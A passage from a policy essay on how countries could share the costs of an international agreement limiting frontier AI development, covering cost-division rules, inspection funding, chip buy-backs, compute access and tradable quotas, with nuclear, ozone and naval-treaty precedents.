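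The practical argument for paying the United States is that there may be no agreement otherwise, but this applies only if the American government sees little danger. Suppose that limits cost the United States $5 trillion over ten years, and that it values its citizens' lives at $10 million each, somewhat less than its regulators do. The limits are then worth accepting without payment if they reduce the chance of extinction by at least 0.15 percentage points. A government that took the 10% estimate seriously, and thought the limits would work, would want the agreement even if it received nothing for signing.

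A government that believed the risk was near zero would need payment and would also be the member most tempted to take the money and cheat, so any payment would have to come in instalments after inspectors had confirmed compliance. The size of the payments is another obstacle. A loss of $5 trillion over ten years is $500 billion a year, more than twice the roughly $210 billion that rich countries gave in official development aid in 2024. A transfer only has to cover the gap between a country's loss and its gain, but even a fifth of that loss would be politically impossible for most contributors.

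Concessions on trade or security are more realistic than cash payments. The United States could also compensate its own companies and investors, who would bear much of the loss while the whole population shared the gain.

### Four ways to divide the cost

Governments could divide the total cost of 150 according to ability to pay, benefit received, share of the chip stock, or responsibility for the risk. Suppose that A has 55% of the three countries' income, B 35% and C 10%. A owns 70% of the chips, B 25% and C 5%. A has carried out 80% of past frontier training and B the other 20%. The table shows each country's final result under each rule, after transfers that bring its cost to the share the rule assigns.

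| Cost divided by | A | B | C | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay | +7.5 | +7.5 | +35 | nobody |
| Benefit received | +22.5 | +15 | +12.5 | nobody |
| Share of chips | −15 | +22.5 | +42.5 | A |
| Responsibility | −30 | +30 | +50 | A |

Only division by benefit guarantees that every country gains whenever the agreement is worthwhile overall. If G is the total gain and L the total loss, a country that gains g bears a cost of g × L/G, which leaves it with

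g × (1 − L/G).

This is positive whenever G is larger than L. Unfortunately, the rule depends on the one quantity that governments can misstate most easily.

Dividing the cost by ability to pay is simpler, since governments already know each other's national income and use it to set contributions to the United Nations. In this example, no country's cost would exceed its gain, but that could change with slightly different incomes. If A and B each had 45% of the income, B would bear a cost of 67.5 for a gain of 60.

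A charge based on chips could use figures that a working chip register would already contain, and it discourages countries from adding capacity. But the country that is already losing most would also pay the most, so the charge suits small costs, such as inspectors' salaries, better than the whole economic loss.

Costs could be divided by responsibility, on the principle that polluters should pay. This principle is harder to apply to AI than to a chemical spill, because the harm has not happened and people everywhere use the models that frontier developers trained. It is also unclear whether the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would share responsibility because they sell the equipment. The principle is strongest as a reason not to charge poor countries, which did almost nothing to create the danger.

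### What the proposals say about money

The MIRI draft has only one clause on shared funding, in Article III, which requires the members of the Executive Council to pay for the coalition's regular budget and decide how to split it. The United States and China would therefore pay the whole budget at first. The draft doesn't specify an amount or set up a fund for countries that lose revenue or investment.

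In its later essay on countries outside the agreement, MIRI adds that wealthier members should share costs with lower-income ones and give them technical help. It expects small countries to hesitate over the cost of monitoring, which is large relative to their economies, and suggests that the founders pay for most of it in the early years. The essay includes no amounts or formula and does not explain how a wealthy member outside the council, such as Japan, would contribute.

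Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, has no financing terms. The incentive it offers is access to the most advanced chips, which only countries that pass an international agency's checks may import. Belfield admits that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent this. The right to buy chips is valuable to these importers but worth little to a country that cannot afford any.

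Belfield describes a separate project in which the United States and its allies would build frontier AI together. It would borrow from the F-35 fighter programme, where partners that pay more receive more technology and earlier deliveries. Members of such a project get a product in return for their share of the cost, whereas a limit on AI gives its members only safety, which countries that paid nothing would enjoy too.

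In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would not benefit by default. This identifies the recipients, but a burden-sharing rule must also specify who pays and how much. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources such as chips, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing profits. A training cap would mainly be a problem for profit-sharing, because it could reduce future profits.

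The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* calls for a consortium, backed by the G7 countries and open to all, that would register large clusters and study how the distribution of compute affects poorer regions. The proposal includes no budget or rule for sharing costs.

The most specific figures come from a proposal by France's national AI commission, which Belfield mentions. The commission recommended a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments, companies and foundations launched a public-interest AI foundation with initial commitments of $400 million. Neither the proposed fund nor the foundation was meant to compensate anyone for limits on AI.

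### Paying for inspections

The cost of inspections is the easiest to share because it is small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year, of which about €150 million pays for nuclear safeguards. With this €150 million and some voluntary contributions, the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Scher and colleagues note that it uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

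Inspecting computation would probably cost more per site. If 1,000 data centres each needed ten inspectors at $200,000 a year, the total would be $2 billion a year. That is $100 a year for each of 20 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.3% of what an H100 cost in 2025. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend $2 billion on capital investment in less than a day.

IAEA members pay mainly according to national income, and poorer countries pay less towards safeguards. The United States contributes about a quarter. This arrangement has given the agency a fairly dependable income for decades, although some members pay late. But money did not make up for weak legal powers. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency obtained broader rights of access only afterwards.

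The MIRI draft relies on two contributors, each of which would pay about $1 billion in this example. Both could afford that, but either could cripple the inspectorate by withholding its share. A compulsory fee on registered chips would be safer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and they cannot choose a cheaper or more lenient inspector.

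### Access to compute and models

A training cap would free many of the chips that developers now use for research, and members could lend some of this capacity to countries that joined. A reserve of 5% of the world's compute, or a million H100-equivalents, would be worth about $17.5 billion a year at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The chips would stay in monitored data centres, so the lenders could withdraw access from a country that broke the rules.

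MIRI proposes this kind of access for socially beneficial uses. But Article XIII of its draft gives members no right to models that others trained unless the owner agrees. A country with borrowed chips could run models with public weights, but its access to the best version of Claude or ChatGPT would depend on a private company. Governments could pay the companies for discounted service, which would be safer than handing over the weights.

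Computing power is also useless without electricity, network connections and trained staff. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* observes that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems. A poor country might gain more from $10 million spent on hospital records and technicians than from $10 million worth of chip time.

The nuclear precedent justifies some caution. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, but names no sum. The treaty attracted 191 parties, though many probably joined more for security than for access, and only about 30 countries operate nuclear power reactors. Iran has used the same article to defend its uranium enrichment, which shows how a broad promise of access can protect the activity a treaty is meant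 to control. An AI agreement should promise supervised use of chips and leave out any general right to develop AI.

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides some money to fulfil the promise. Its main fund has a target of around €90 million a year in voluntary contributions from members, for work such as cancer treatment and crop research in about 150 countries and territories. The average of about €600,000 each is enough to give poorer members a reason to take part in the agency, but not to compensate them for a serious economic loss. Donors also cannot easily choose the beneficiaries. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had received more than $55 million through the programme over about a decade.

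Recipients have the opposite worry, that a powerful supplier will cut them off for unrelated reasons. To reassure buyers of nuclear fuel, the IAEA set up a reserve in Kazakhstan with about $150 million in voluntary contributions, a third of it from a private organisation supported by Warren Buffett. The reserve holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor. No country drew on it in the first five years after the uranium arrived, so it has not yet been tested in a crisis. A compute reserve controlled by several governments could offer similar insurance, but its chips would become obsolete within a few years.

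### Buying out chips and their makers

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from owners of small clusters who would otherwise have to move them to monitored sites. Subsidised electricity could make those sites more attractive. Governments would also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret.

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying 2% of the world's compute would cost roughly $12 billion, and buying all of it about $620 billion. Moving chips is much cheaper than destroying them, because chips that are moved can continue to earn money.

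A chip buy-back that pays a generous price could encourage companies to make more chips. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories earned valuable credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. Some appear to have made more refrigerant so that they could destroy more of the gas. A buy-back should therefore cover only chips that existed before it was announced, and the price should fall each month.

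The United States successfully bought out some of Russia's weapons uranium after the Cold War. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of it into reactor fuel and received about $17 billion over 20 years. The fuel supplied around a tenth of American electricity. Both countries gained, since the diluted uranium had a commercial use and Russia could not easily reverse the process. Chips in a monitored data centre also keep their commercial use, but their owner could return them to forbidden work if the inspectors left.

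The best precedent for compensation is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to create the fund. It pays the agreed extra cost of complying for developing countries, which also had about ten years longer than richer countries to phase out the main chemicals. Donors contribute roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues, and donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that decides how to spend the money.

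The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has received more than $4 billion since 1991, including a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to stop producing CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, with payment dependent on verified cuts. Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty controls. Scientists later traced new emissions of one banned CFC to eastern China by measuring the air, but there is no equivalent check for secret computation.

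The design of the Montreal Protocol's fund would suit AI much better than its $4 billion budget, which four American companies spend on capital investment in about two days. The fund was cheap because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. A company that wants to sell superintelligence has no safe substitute to offer, so "extra cost" would have to mean lost profit, which is much larger and harder to verify. A fund of this type would be most useful for paying poorer countries to register chips, train inspectors and replace services they lose.

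Chip-producing regions would need different help. The European Union set aside nearly €20 billion between 2021 and 2027 for regions that depend on coal and other carbon-intensive industries, and members of an AI agreement could do something similar for parts of Taiwan and South Korea. A production cap might hurt chipmakers less than expected, though, because prices could rise. If the cap halved the number of chips and the price doubled, their revenue would stay the same. When Japan limited its car exports to the United States in 1981, its carmakers were able to charge more. Governments should therefore compensate producers only after they lose money, and pay workers before shareholders.

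MIRI wants member countries to pay for former AI developers to move into safer work, partly to make it harder for countries outside the agreement to hire them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries funded a centre in Moscow that gave weapons scientists civilian research projects. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so a grant of $500,000 a year for each would cost $2.5 billion a year. Many of them earn far more than that, so the grants would work best alongside a legal ban on the restricted research.

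### Tradable quotas and the naval ratios

Governments could combine a limit with compensation by issuing tradable permits. Suppose they allow ten million new H100-equivalents a year, and each one needs a permit that sells for $5,000. If they distributed the permits among countries by population, the United States would receive about 400,000. If American companies wanted six million chips a year, they would have to buy 5.6 million permits from other countries, for $28 billion a year.

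If governments distributed the permits by existing ownership, American companies would receive at least 7.1 million, because they own 71% of the world's AI compute. They could sell the surplus for $5.5 billion. The number of new chips is the same under either formula, but the choice changes America's financial position by $33.5 billion a year. One compromise is to start with existing ownership and move gradually towards population, which gives current owners time to adjust.

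A quota based on existing ownership also rewards countries that build quickly before the count. Negotiators could avoid this rush by choosing a date that has already passed, but a past date can leave some countries with surplus quota. The Kyoto Protocol based Russia's and Ukraine's limits on their 1990 emissions, from before their economies collapsed, so both had large surpluses to sell without cutting emissions.

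Trading permits is riskier for compute than for greenhouse gases. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever somebody emits it, while a million chips in one country are more dangerous than a million spread across a hundred countries. A permit scheme would need to cap how many permits each country could hold, and should cover only chips in monitored data centres. Training allowances should not be tradable, since a developer could buy ten allowances of 10^23 FLOP and combine them into one run of 10^24 FLOP.

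The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 divided a limit on capital ships among five countries without trading or payments. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. These shares roughly matched the countries' existing naval strength. The United States also gave up many unfinished ships, so its building programme was useful in the negotiations even though most of those ships never sailed.

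Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage and received 60%. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made the smaller fleet safer. This security concession compensated Japan, as a cash transfer compensates A in the example. An AI agreement could similarly offer China relief from some export controls, though the Carnegie Endowment advises against trading chips for safety commitments.

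The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped an expensive competition in battleships for more than a decade, but the navies then competed in cruisers, whose total tonnage it did not limit. Many Japanese officers considered their country's smaller share humiliating, and Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave. Fixed shares are especially likely to cause resentment in AI, where a country's position can change within a few years. A compute quota would need a scheduled review, with a formula for new shares that governments accept before they know which of them it will favour.
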